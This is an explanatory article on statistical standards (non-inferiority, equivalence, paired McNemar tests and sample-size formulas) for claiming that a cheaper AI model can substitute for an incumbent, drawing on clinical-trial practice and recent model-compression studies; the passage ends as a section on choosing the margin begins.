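# Statistical standards for claiming that a cheaper AI model is an acceptable substitute

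## What a substitution claim asserts and how clinical trials test one

A substitution claim is the statement that a cheaper AI model (the candidate) can replace the model now in use (the incumbent) without unacceptable loss. The candidate may be a smaller model, a compressed copy of the incumbent, a "distilled" model that learned from a larger one's outputs, or a product from another supplier. Developers make substitution claims when they release compressed models, and researchers make them when they report the same accuracy for less computing. Buyers often have to consider a substitution, for example when the incumbent is being retired. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering service at the software company Verint that handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was close to retirement. Verint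 faces such a retirement roughly every twelve months, and has to move every product that depends on the old model before the host removes it.

Medicine has dealt with claims of this kind for decades. A new drug that is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one is acceptable as long as it is not much worse. Trial statisticians therefore set a margin, the largest acceptable loss, before they see any data, and they accept the new drug only if the data rule out a loss that large. This is called a non-inferiority test, and it can be applied to AI evaluations with few changes.

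Suppose a team's incumbent model solves 840 of 1,000 test tasks (84%) and a much cheaper candidate solves 830 (83%). The net difference, the candidate's accuracy minus the incumbent's on the same items, is −1 percentage point (pp). An analyst runs a standard significance test and finds that a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in three. The analyst then writes "no significant difference" in the migration memo, but that finding gives the team no reason to switch.

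### Why "no significant difference" does not support the switch

The 1,000 tasks are a sample from the much larger population of tasks the team's users will send. The team cares about each model's true accuracy on that population, which nobody observes. Another 1,000 tasks might have given scores of 836 and 839. A significance test is used to check whether chance in which tasks were sampled could plausibly explain the gap between the models.

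*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) defines the standard terms. The null hypothesis is the default position, here that the two models have equal true accuracy. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold called α, usually 5%, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and reports a difference. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and α caps how often this happens. Failing to reject a false one is a type II error. The frequency of type II errors depends on the amount of data and the size of the real difference, and α does not cap it. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.

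For the team, the serious mistake is to adopt a candidate that is worse than the incumbent. In an ordinary significance test, this is a type II error, and the test does not cap its rate. Suppose only the incumbent succeeds on 55 of the 1,000 tasks, only the candidate succeeds on 45, and both succeed or both fail on the other 900. With models that disagree this often, the test would fail to detect a true loss of 2 percentage points about half the time.

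With fewer tasks, the test is less able to detect a difference, and Singh (2026) writes in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable." For example, the incumbent might solve all five tasks in an evaluation and the candidate none. If the two models were equally good, each task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. The probability of the same model solving all five would then be 2 in 32, or 6.25%. Because this is above the 5% threshold, the exact form of the test reports no significant difference even for the most extreme result that five tasks can produce.

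Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. Greene and colleagues, whose count appears in *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, examined 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, the claim rested on a non-significant superiority test, and only 23% used an appropriate test with a boundary set beforehand. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, sampled 599 psychology articles and estimate that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a non-significant finding presented it as showing no effect.

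Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence also creates a bad incentive. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) examine projects that counted a replication as successful when both the original study and the repeat were non-significant. They point out that small enough samples will nearly always meet this criterion. A vendor who wants to announce "no significant difference" can likewise improve its chances by testing less.

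### Three tests and the error each one controls

The remedy is to change the null hypothesis. Let d be the true net difference and Δ, a positive number, be the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates*, a 2026 paper on evaluating prediction models, states the non-inferiority hypotheses for a candidate whose advantage is lower cost or a simpler design. The null hypothesis is d ≤ −Δ, so the candidate is presumed unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise.

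| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative | Type I error | The interval for d must lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | d ≤ 0 | d > 0 | Calling the candidate better when it is not | above 0 |
| Non-inferiority | d ≤ −Δ | d > −Δ | Accepting a candidate whose loss is Δ or more | above −Δ |
| Equivalence | d ≤ −Δ or d ≥ Δ | −Δ < d < Δ | Calling two models equivalent when they differ by Δ or more | between −Δ and Δ |

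Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, remark that the non-inferiority null seems backwards because it is not "null". This reversal makes the test useful because adopting a bad candidate becomes a type I error, whose probability is capped at α. Rejecting a good candidate becomes the type II error, which loses the team some savings and can be made less likely by testing on more tasks. A small evaluation leaves the candidate unproven, so the party making the claim has a reason to test more.

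The equivalence test in the table usually consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). One checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain that large. The analyst declares equivalence only if both succeed. Because the true difference cannot lie beyond both bounds at once, running two tests does not raise the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence above the level of a single test.

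### Reading the verdict from a confidence interval

In practice, one confidence interval is enough to answer all three questions, so there is no need to compute three sets of p-values. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. In the team's data, only the incumbent solves 55 tasks and only the candidate solves 45, so the interval for the net difference runs from −2.96 to +0.96 pp (the next section explains the calculation along with the paired test).

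The interval contains zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. If the team had settled on a margin of 3 pp, the candidate is non-inferior, though barely, because the whole interval lies above −3. The data do not establish non-inferiority at a margin of 2 pp, since the interval includes losses larger than that. The null result is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

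A hasty evaluation might instead use 50 tasks, of which the incumbent solves 42 and the candidate 37. Only the incumbent solves 8 of the tasks, and only the candidate solves 3. The p-value is 0.23, so the memo could again read "no significant difference". But the interval runs from roughly −23 to +3 percentage points, and no reasonable margin would allow a 23-point loss.

Schumi and Wittes distinguish five possible outcomes of a non-inferiority trial. The table below shows one interval for each at a margin of 3 percentage points, and whether that interval also establishes equivalence. The second interval is the team's, the fourth is an example from Schumi and Wittes, and the others are invented.

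| Interval for d (pp) | Difference from zero | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 to +3.4 | better | yes | not shown |
| −2.96 to +0.96 | unresolved | yes | yes |
| −4.1 to +1.9 | unresolved | not shown | not shown |
| −2.7 to −1.5 | worse | yes | yes |
| −5.2 to −1.2 | worse | not shown | not shown |

The interval from −2.7 to −1.5 shows that the candidate is worse, but by less than the loss the team agreed to accept, so it is also non-inferior. This is an ordinary finding. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the same pattern for equivalence tests on large samples, where a difference can be real and still too small to matter. People most often misread the interval from −4.1 to +1.9, taking it as evidence that the candidate is inferior. The evaluation was too small to decide, so the team should report that the question remains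 open.

The level of the interval also matters. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union. Its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that was open for comment until 31 May 2026, calls for a two-sided 95% interval, which holds the type I error at 2.5%. Many papers instead use TOST at α = 5%, which corresponds to a 90% interval. This small difference can change the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a model of 1.5 billion parameters with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the sound quality of its results, using a five-point scale and a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the mean difference is +0.002 to +0.229, so the two count as equivalent even though the interval excludes zero. By the usual normal approximation, the 95% interval would run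 from about −0.02 to +0.251. It would include zero, but equivalence would fail because the upper limit exceeds the margin by about 0.001 points.

Verint's migration shows that the choice among these rules can change which models a team accepts. Casey and colleagues planned to eliminate any model with a measurable decrease in correctness relative to Claude 3 Haiku. They instead applied a superiority test, eliminating every model whose 90% interval included negative values because they could not confidently claim an improvement. Google's Gemma 3 27B failed this test, with intervals of −4.75 to +5.97 pp on the company's own test questions and −0.68 to +7.61 pp on HotpotQA, a public question set. It would have passed the planned rule, because neither interval was entirely below zero. It would also have passed a non-inferiority test on both sets at a margin of 5 pp, but only on HotpotQA at 2 pp.

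The strict rule was little obstacle for Verint because newer models had overtaken its old incumbent, Claude 3 Haiku. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was in a lower price tier and still beat Haiku by an estimated 9.8 percentage points on the company's questions and 6.4 on HotpotQA. A team that wants to replace a current top model with a cheaper one will seldom find one that performs better, so a superiority rule would block nearly every saving.

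### What drug trials needed these tests for

Two problems pushed medicine towards non-inferiority trials. One arises when a treatment's advantage is something other than efficacy. For example, Schumi and Wittes suggest that investigators studying a drug to prevent tuberculosis might give up a little benefit for a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects. The advantage can also be large. In the SANO trial, which *Beyond the P Value* summarises, patients with oesophageal cancer who had finished chemoradiotherapy could have active surveillance instead of going straight to surgery. Surveillance was non-inferior on two-year survival (75% against 70%) and spared selected patients a high-risk operation.

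The other problem is ethical. The cleanest way to show that a drug works is to compare it with a placebo. But once a proven treatment exists for a condition that kills or does irreversible injury, it is unethical to assign patients to a placebo, as The Medical Letter's *Non-inferiority trials* (2011) explains. The new drug then has to be compared with the proven treatment.

These two problems lead to two aims, which EMA distinguishes. A trial of absolute efficacy compares the new drug with an existing one to show indirectly that the new drug beats no treatment. The new drug need not be as good as the old one. A trial of relative efficacy tests whether the new drug is worse than the comparator by more than a clinically acceptable amount. Suppose the old drug cures 60% of patients and a placebo 40%. A new drug that cures 45% has absolute efficacy, but most doctors would still refuse to replace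 the old drug with it.

Replacing a model is nearly always a question of relative efficacy, because the team already has the incumbent. Users would notice a fall from 84% to 65%, even if 65% were far better than having no model. An exception can arise when a team moves into a region where the original model is unavailable, a situation Casey and colleagues mention. If the alternative there is no service, "better than nothing" may be the right standard, provided the team says so and does not claim that the candidate matches the incumbent.

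AI evaluation also avoids the ethical problem of using a placebo. EMA regards a trial with three arms (new drug, old drug, placebo) as scientifically ideal but often hard to justify. Running a third, deliberately weak model on the same tasks harms no one and requires only computing time. It also tests whether the benchmark has assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish good models from bad ones, which a later section discusses.

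### When non-inferiority is enough and when equivalence is needed

Non-inferiority is enough when better performance is welcome. For example, there is no reason to set an upper limit on how many tasks a replacement coding assistant solves. Medicine uses equivalence when a difference in either direction would be a defect. Schumi and Wittes mention generic drugs, which must be biologically the same as the drugs they copy, and vaccine lots, which must produce consistent immune responses.

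The corresponding case for models arises when someone has tuned a downstream system to the incumbent. For example, an insurer might use a model to flag claims for human review and employ enough reviewers for the 6% of claims it flags today. A candidate that flags 9% may catch more fraud but will give the reviewers more claims than they can handle, while one that flags 3% will leave them idle and let through cases the incumbent would have flagged. Similarly, if a research group uses one model to grade answers year after year, switching to either a more generous or a harsher grader would make the new grades no longer comparable with the old ones.

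Two models can be equally accurate and still behave differently, however. Singh compared compressed models with their originals across 1,707 model-task pairs. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. A team whose software depends on a particular behaviour, such as the rate of flags, the rate of refusals or the length of answers, has to test that behaviour directly, as an outcome with its own margin.

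Some requirements need no margin. Verint's service needs answers in a fixed XML structure that other software reads. Casey and colleagues dropped both of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models because they could not produce this structure consistently, before anyone compared their correctness.

### What the claim has to specify

"The candidate is as good as the incumbent" is not yet something a test can confirm or refute. It needs two models with their settings, a population of tasks, an outcome and a margin. (EMA asks trial sponsors for much the same: the treatments, the population, the variable they measure and how they summarise it.)

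A substitution claim includes the settings because the same model can behave differently under different ones. Qwen3-32B had trouble with Verint's XML format until the prompt included a few correctly formatted examples. Turning on the same model's reasoning mode raised the share of answers with unwanted phrases from 2.1% to 7.5% on the company's questions. Scoring matters at least as much. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical output. A margin of 2 pp is therefore meaningless unless the same scoring rule applies to both models.

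The tasks sampled determine how widely a result applies. When Casey and colleagues tried an automatically optimised prompt on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, its estimated correctness rose by 8 pp on the company's questions but showed no gain on HotpotQA (−0.45 pp). Generalising from either set to the other would have been misleading. A public benchmark supports a claim about tasks like those in the benchmark, so a team with different users needs a sample of those users' requests.

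Plain accuracy, used as the outcome, may combine failures that differ in severity. Verint prefers "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer, but most automated metrics mark both as incorrect. Two models with 83% accuracy could therefore be very different products. The saving is also a measured quantity. In a worked example, Krishnamachari reports a 40% reduction in computing, with an interval of 36% to 44%, alongside the interval for performance.

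The margin has to be set before anyone sees the data. Someone who has already seen the team's interval of −2.96 to +0.96 can pick a margin of 3 pp and pass, or 2 pp and fail. EMA strongly discourages setting or changing the margin afterwards, because a sponsor can hardly prove that the results did not drive the choice. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which tests compressed code-writing models on 542 tasks, discloses that its 3 pp margin was set after the data were in. At two of the model sizes, the corrected p-value for non-inferiority was 0.051 by one method and 0.041 by another, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, so a slightly tighter margin could have reversed the favourable reading. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of when a search agent should call on a separate verifier, set its 2 pp margin before the full run and also reported results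 for margins of 1 and 1.5 pp.

The team's claim might then be that, on requests like those in last quarter's logs, the candidate's success rate is less than 2 pp below the incumbent's when it is run with the production prompt and scored by the current script. If 2 pp was the team's margin, 830 against 840 on these 1,000 tasks does not establish that claim, and the team can either run more tasks or keep the incumbent. EMA cautions that passing the test does not settle the decision, which must also weigh safety and the quality of the study, and the same applies here.

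## The paired test and how many items it needs

Both models attempted the same 1,000 tasks, so the team has more information than the totals of 840 and 830. It can also see which tasks each model solved. The interval of −2.96 to +0.96 pp assumed that only the incumbent solved 55 tasks and only the candidate solved 45. The same totals fit many other splits, including this one, in which the models disagree a little more often:

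| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 770 | 70 | 840 |
| Incumbent wrong | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

On 130 of the tasks, exactly one of the two models succeeds, so the discordance rate (which some papers call churn or the flip rate) is 13%. The net difference is still −1 pp, but it now comes from 70 losses and 60 gains, which makes it less certain.

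### From the table to an interval

Let D be the difference on a single task: −1 if only the incumbent succeeds, +1 if only the candidate does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average of D is the net difference, (60 − 70)/1,000 = −0.01. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. D² equals 1 on the discordant tasks and 0 on all others, so its average is the discordance rate, p_d. Therefore

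Var(D) = p_d − d² = 0.13 − 0.0001 = 0.1299.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for comparing a language model with an optimised copy of itself. Dividing this expression by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured net difference and the true one, which is 1.14 pp here. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the estimate, and a 95% interval 1.96.

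| How the analyst treats the scores of 840 and 830 | 90% interval (pp) | 95% interval (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, 55 losses and 45 gains | −2.64 to +0.64 | −2.96 to +0.96 |
| Paired, 70 losses and 60 gains | −2.87 to +0.87 | −3.23 to +1.23 |
| Unpaired | −3.73 to +1.73 | −4.25 to +2.25 |

With 70 losses and 60 gains, the candidate passes a 3 pp margin on the 90% interval but fails it on the 95% interval, because the one-sided p-value for non-inferiority is 0.040. That is below the 5% error rate of the 90% interval but above the 2.5% rate of the 95% interval. Using the 95% interval takes about 27% more tasks for the same power. Either interval is reasonable, but the team has to choose one when it sets the margin.

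Papers also use "95%" for both rules. For one comparison of two models, *Beyond Point Estimates* reports a 95% interval of −0.097 to −0.047 and a 95% one-sided lower bound of −0.093. The one-sided bound is the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval. A reader who sees only "95% confidence" therefore cannot tell whether the chance of accepting a bad candidate is 5% or 2.5%.

### What the unpaired interval gets wrong

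The unpaired interval would be correct if the team had tested each model on a separate sample of tasks. Its variance is the sum of the two models' variances, 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.2755, which assumes that one model's success on a task is unrelated to the other's. If that were true, the models would disagree on about 276 tasks. They disagree on 130, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. An unpaired analysis would need about 2.1 times as many tasks to reach the same precision.

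Ignoring the pairing inflates the standard error even more when the models are closely related. Kübler and colleagues take accuracy near 50% and a discordance rate of 10% as typical for an optimised copy, and calculate that the standard error is then about 2.2 times too large. This makes the candidate fail a non-inferiority test more often than it should, but favours it in an ordinary significance test, which becomes more likely to miss real losses.

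The paired method also works for graded scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) tests whether translation scores on a 100-point scale are equivalent within 3 points, pairing each text segment's scores under two conditions. Here D is the difference between the two scores, and the analyst estimates its variance directly from the data. The paper also runs an unpaired version as a check and reaches the same conclusions.

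### Detecting a degradation and ruling one out

The standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong data is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant items and treats each as a coin toss that is fair if the two models are equally accurate. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use an exact, one-sided version to check whether an optimised model has got worse. For the team, the p-value is the probability of 70 or more heads in 130 tosses, which is about 0.215. The test would flag the candidate at the 5% level only if the candidate lost at least 75 of the 130 discordant tasks.

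The power of the test depends on the true loss, the number of items n and the discordance rate. By the normal approximation in the paper, the test flags a true loss δ with probability

Φ(δ√(n/p_d) − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With 1,000 tasks and 13% discordance, the test flags a 2 pp loss 54% of the time. A team that adopts every unflagged candidate would therefore adopt such a model 46% of the time. A non-inferiority test with a 2 pp margin would accept it only 5% of the time.

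Kübler and colleagues tried their test on models they had good reason to think were unchanged and on models that might have degraded. They used 25,282 items from six benchmarks (20,282 for the largest model), and flagged a model if any of three ways of combining the benchmarks gave a p-value below 5%. Most of the altered models were "quantized", meaning they store numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computing. The intervals below are calculated from the differences and standard errors in the paper.

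| Model and change | Net difference (pp) | Flagged | 95% interval (pp) | Non-inferior at 2 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same command run again | +0.02 | no | −0.12 to +0.16 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit floating-point copy | +0.04 | no | −0.33 to +0.41 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | −0.79 | yes | −1.16 to −0.42 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | yes | −2.16 to −1.30 | not shown |
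| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | −0.29 | yes | −0.56 to −0.02 | yes |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 4-bit weights | −0.87 | yes | −1.28 to −0.46 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, pruned and distilled | −2.59 | yes | −3.16 to −2.02 | no |

Kübler and colleagues tried four changes that are lossless in theory: rerunning the same command, switching the software that serves the model, using one graphics processor instead of eight, and moving to an older type of processor. The test correctly flagged none of them. It did flag a fall of 39 percentage points in a 4-bit copy of the 70B Llama model. They traced this to a probable bug in the serving software, because the fall was much less severe when they spot-checked the copy in other software.

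Counting disagreements alone would not have separated the good copies from the bad. The 8-bit floating-point copy of the smaller Llama model disagreed with the original on 8.7% of items, with 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains. The copy with an 8-bit cache (the model's working memory of the text so far) disagreed on a similar share, 9.0%, but it lost accuracy overall, with 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains.

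The table also shows that a flagged model can be an acceptable substitute. The 8-bit cache lowers the smaller Llama model's accuracy by between 0.4 and 1.2 pp, which a buyer with a 2 pp margin could accept. On small samples, the test can also miss a model that has degraded. On MuSR, a set of 756 multistep reasoning problems, the 4-bit copy of the same Llama model had 37 losses and 34 gains. The p-value for that benchmark alone is about 0.41, so the test would not flag the copy, although the larger evaluation shows that it did degrade. The MuSR data do not establish non-inferiority at 2 pp either, because the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −2.6 to +1.8 pp.

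Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a model that barely escapes a flag may still have degraded slightly, and that a flagged model can still be useful. Their test suits an engineer who wants to find bugs after a software change that should not affect accuracy. Singh describes the step from their work to a substitution claim as a move from detection to certification.

### How many items a non-inferiority test needs

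The required number of items follows from the same standard error. Because d² is tiny beside p_d, the standard error is approximately √(p_d/n). The candidate passes if its measured net difference is more than z_α standard errors above −Δ, where Δ is the margin and z_α is 1.645 for a type I error of 5%. If the true net difference is d, the probability of passing is

Φ((Δ + d)/√(p_d/n) − z_α).

For 80% power, the expression inside the brackets must equal z_β = 0.842. Solving for n gives

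n = p_d (z_α + z_β)² / (Δ + d)².

When the models are truly equal, d is zero and the denominator is simply the squared margin. At 13% discordance, the team would need these numbers of tasks for 80% power:

| True net difference | Margin 1 pp | Margin 2 pp | Margin 3 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 pp | 2,010 | 890 | 500 |
| 0 | 8,040 | 2,010 | 890 |
| −0.5 pp | 32,150 | 3,570 | 1,290 |
| −1 pp | no number is enough | 8,040 | 2,010 |

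Halving the distance between the true difference and −Δ quadruples the number of tasks needed, whether the margin is tighter or the candidate is expected to be worse. At a 2 pp margin, the team needs about 2,010 tasks if the models are equal, but about 8,040 if the candidate is 1 pp worse. With the team's present 1,000 tasks, an equal candidate has a 54% chance of passing and one that is 1 pp worse has only a 22% chance, even though both would be acceptable. If the true loss equals the margin, the candidate passes 5% of the time however many tasks the team runs.

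The team has already measured a difference of −1 pp, so planning for a true difference of zero would be optimistic. It also should not add tasks to the first 1,000 and retest at the same significance level until the candidate passes, since each retest gives a bad candidate another chance to pass. It can instead draw a fresh sample of the planned size or use a design that allows interim looks at the data.

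*Beyond Point Estimates* gives a more general version of the formula, in which the analyst estimates the variance from pilot data. In a simulated comparison, the formula gave a sample size of 7,200 observations for 80% power, and the measured power was 80.2%. But the formula doesn't help if the analyst's guess about the candidate's performance is poor. The paper also compares a program that recognises people's activities from smartphone sensors with a lighter version of it. A pilot on three people suggested that the lighter version would lose 0.015 on macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over the activities. On 25 other people it lost 0.072, twice the margin of 0.036, so more data would only have made the failure clearer.

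Items on which the models agree take as much computation as the others but add almost nothing to the test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items on which disagreement is unlikely. They ran the original Llama model ten times, with some randomness, on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult exam questions. On 5,604 of them, it was right every time or wrong every time. Dropping these questions removed almost half the work but kept 86% of the original model's disagreements with the 4-bit copy and 89% of those with the 8-bit cache version.

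This works well for detecting a degradation, but for a non-inferiority test the team must also adjust the margin. A 2 pp loss on the full set becomes a loss of nearly 4 pp once half the questions are removed. If the team keeps its 2 pp margin on the reduced set, it applies a standard almost twice as strict as intended. It can instead count the removed questions as ties, but that ignores the disagreements among them (11% to 14% of the total in these two comparisons) and may hide part of the loss.

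### Discordance sets the number, not difficulty

Singh applied the formula to disagreement rates from public records of compressed models and their originals. The table gives the resulting item counts for a margin of 2 percentage points, a 5% error rate on each side and a true difference of zero. Singh recommends the median for a typical case and the 75th percentile for cautious planning. The last column is a correction, explained below.

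| Benchmark | Median discordance | Items at median | Items at 75th percentile | Items at median for equivalence with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 681 | 720 |
| BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks) | 4.4% | 681 | 928 | 940 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,035 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 3,068 | 1,640 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 4,005 | 3,000 |
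| All eleven benchmarks | 12.0% | 1,855 | 3,478 | 2,570 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU, with a median accuracy for the original models of 37% against 49%, yet the paired test needs almost three times as many items on MMLU. A task that both models fail has D = 0, just like a task that both solve, so a very hard benchmark can still add little noise to the comparison. Difficulty matters in the unpaired formula because the variance there depends on each model's accuracy. That formula gives similar numbers for the two benchmarks, 7,233 items for GPQA and 7,727 for MMLU.

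However, the low count for GPQA may be due as much to the models as to the benchmark. Singh combined an older collection of 1,398 comparisons, mostly involving 2023 models compressed by volunteers, with a newer collection of 309 from one vendor's recent compressions of Llama 3.1. Median discordance was 13.7% in the older collection and 4.8% in the newer one. The comparisons for MMLU, GSM8K and three other benchmarks add up to exactly 1,398, and those for GPQA, BBH, MuSR and three others add up to exactly 309. Each benchmark's figure therefore appears to come from only one collection, and the gap between MMLU and GPQA seems to be partly due to cruder compression of the older models.

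Kübler and colleagues avoid this problem by running the same pair of models on every benchmark. The 4-bit copy of the smaller Llama model disagreed with the original on 7.6% of GPQA items, 10.3% of MMLU-Pro items and 18.9% of items in MATH, a set of competition problems. Discordance rates do differ between benchmarks, then, but nobody should assume that a new pair of models will have the rate in a published table. Singh likewise warns against applying the figures to benchmarks or compression methods outside the records.

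A team that is changing supplier has even less reason to rely on Singh's figures, which all come from compressed copies. It can measure the discordance rate directly by running both models on a few hundred tasks. It can also calculate an upper limit from the accuracies it expects. Models that fail on 16% and 17% of tasks can disagree on at most 33%, if they never fail on the same task. With a 2 pp margin and a true difference of zero, this worst case requires about 5,100 tasks.

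The number of items needed depends on the discordance rate. Kübler and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants a 95% chance of detecting a 0.2 pp drop. By their power formula, that user needs about 81,000 items if the models disagree on 3% of them and about 243,000 if they disagree on 9%.

### Singh's counts are too low for equivalence

Singh's item counts give a two-sided equivalence test only about 60% power, not the 80% Singh states. The test fails if the measured difference falls too close to either −Δ or +Δ. With these counts and a true difference of zero, each of these failures happens 20% of the time. They cannot happen together, so the test fails 40% of the time.

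To bring the total down to 20%, the analyst has to allow 10% on each side. That means replacing z_β = 0.842 with 1.282, the value for 1 − β/2, which raises every count by about 39%. MMLU then needs about 3,000 items instead of 2,164. The appendix on Singh's method explains that z_α is one-sided because each of the two tests runs at level α, but it does not discuss the power term.

Despite the error, Singh's original counts are correct for a non-inferiority test, which a candidate can fail only by being too much worse. A team that would welcome a better candidate can therefore use them unchanged. The correction reverses one of Singh's caveats, that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more items than certifying equivalence within it. At MMLU's median discordance, an ordinary two-sided test needs about 2,750 items to detect a 2 pp difference with 80% power, which is more than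 the original equivalence count of 2,164 but less than the corrected count of 3,000.

### What counts as one observation

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent draws from the population the team cares about. But evaluation sets often contain groups of similar tasks, such as several questions about one document or requests from one customer. If the candidate fails on one request because it misreads a customer's file format, it will probably fail on that customer's other requests too, so ten such failures provide less evidence than ten independent failures would.

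Suppose the team's 1,000 tasks come from 100 customers, ten from each, and the values of D for two tasks from the same customer have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the net difference then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 90% interval widens from (−2.9, +0.9) pp to about (−4.1, +2.1) pp, so the candidate no longer passes the 3 pp margin. At a 2 pp margin, the required number of tasks rises from 2,010 to about 5,630. Adding tasks from new customers would narrow the interval more than adding tasks from the same ones.

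*Beyond Point Estimates* handles this by computing the variance from each group's total. The groups must be independent, but observations within a group can depend on each other in any way. Its simulations used 50 to 200 groups with 100 to 300 observations each. When all the observations in a group were strongly correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. Intervals based on the groups contained it close to 95% of the time, though somewhat less often when there were only 50 groups. In the smartphone example, accounting for which person produced each measurement raised the standard error of the difference between the two programs from 0.004 to 0.013.

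*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, accounts for pairing in one analysis but misses grouping in another. It scores 2,250 dialogues under two criteria, which disagree on 1,016 of them, and correctly treats each dialogue's two scores as a pair by using McNemar's test. Its equivalence tests, however, compare experimental conditions as independent samples of 530 observations, which come from running 106 scenarios through five models. Results on the same scenario are likely to be correlated across models, so treating all 530 as independent probably overstates the evidence. Ignoring the repeated scenarios makes the tests too confident, while ignoring any pairing between conditions makes them too cautious, and the published intervals do not show which error is larger.

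Repeated runs of the same task can mislead in a similar way. If the team copied its table of results ten times, it would have 10,000 rows and a 90% interval of −1.6 to −0.4 pp. The candidate would appear both significantly worse than the incumbent and non-inferior at a 2 pp margin, although the team had learned nothing new. Real reruns do add some information, because a model that samples its answers at random may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the runs for each item and treat that average as a single observation.

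They do this for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, which the company's evaluation software runs 24 times on each question. One of the two benchmarks is AIME 2025, which has only 30 competition problems. Running each problem 24 times gives a better estimate of how often the model solves those 30, but the 720 runs do not count as 720 separate problems. Reruns reduce only the part of the variance that comes from randomness in the answers. If that part were half of the total in the team's comparison, even unlimited reruns could only reduce the required number of tasks from 2,010 to about 1,000.

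A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. Computers round numbers during calculations, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of operations depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests being processed at the same time. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. In the four lossless comparisons by Kübler and colleagues, between 1.3% and 2.8% of items changed from right to wrong or the reverse. They also cite Yuan and colleagues, who found accuracy deviations of up to 9% in reasoning models.

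When Kübler and colleagues reran the same command, 328 of the 331 changes were on MATH, where the model has to write long solutions. Those changes affected 6.6% of the MATH items. At that rate, the sample-size formula gives about 1,010 problems for an 80% chance of showing that a model is non-inferior to itself at a 2 pp margin. A team can measure this baseline rate of change on its own tasks by running the incumbent twice before testing any candidate.

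Another mistake is to treat a few complete runs as the sample. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tests whether a prompt that encourages longer reasoning helps models solve puzzles. It compares prompts, not models, but the statistics are the same. The researchers ran each condition three times with random sampling turned off, then tested the three average scores for equivalence with a 5 pp margin. The longer-reasoning prompt raised scores by only 0.6 to 1.2 pp across twelve models, and the results count as equivalent for the four models whose tests the paper lists in detail.

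The spread of those three averages measures how much the scores vary when the same system repeats the same puzzles. It doesn't measure how much the comparison would change with other puzzles, which is the uncertainty that matters for a general claim. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent samples and call their equivalence finding suggestive. They name McNemar's test on the 5,000 individual puzzles as a stronger design that would need no further model calls. With a margin as wide as 5 pp, that test would probably have settled whether the conditions were equivalent. They could not run it because they had saved the results for each condition without linking them puzzle by puzzle. A team can make this test possible by storing every result with the task's identifier, the model and the run number.

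## Choosing the margin

With 130 disagreements, the 95% interval for the team's candidate runs from −3.23 to +1.23 pp, so the candidate passes at a margin of 4 pp but fails at 3 pp. The choice of margin can matter as much as the data, so it has to be defensible.

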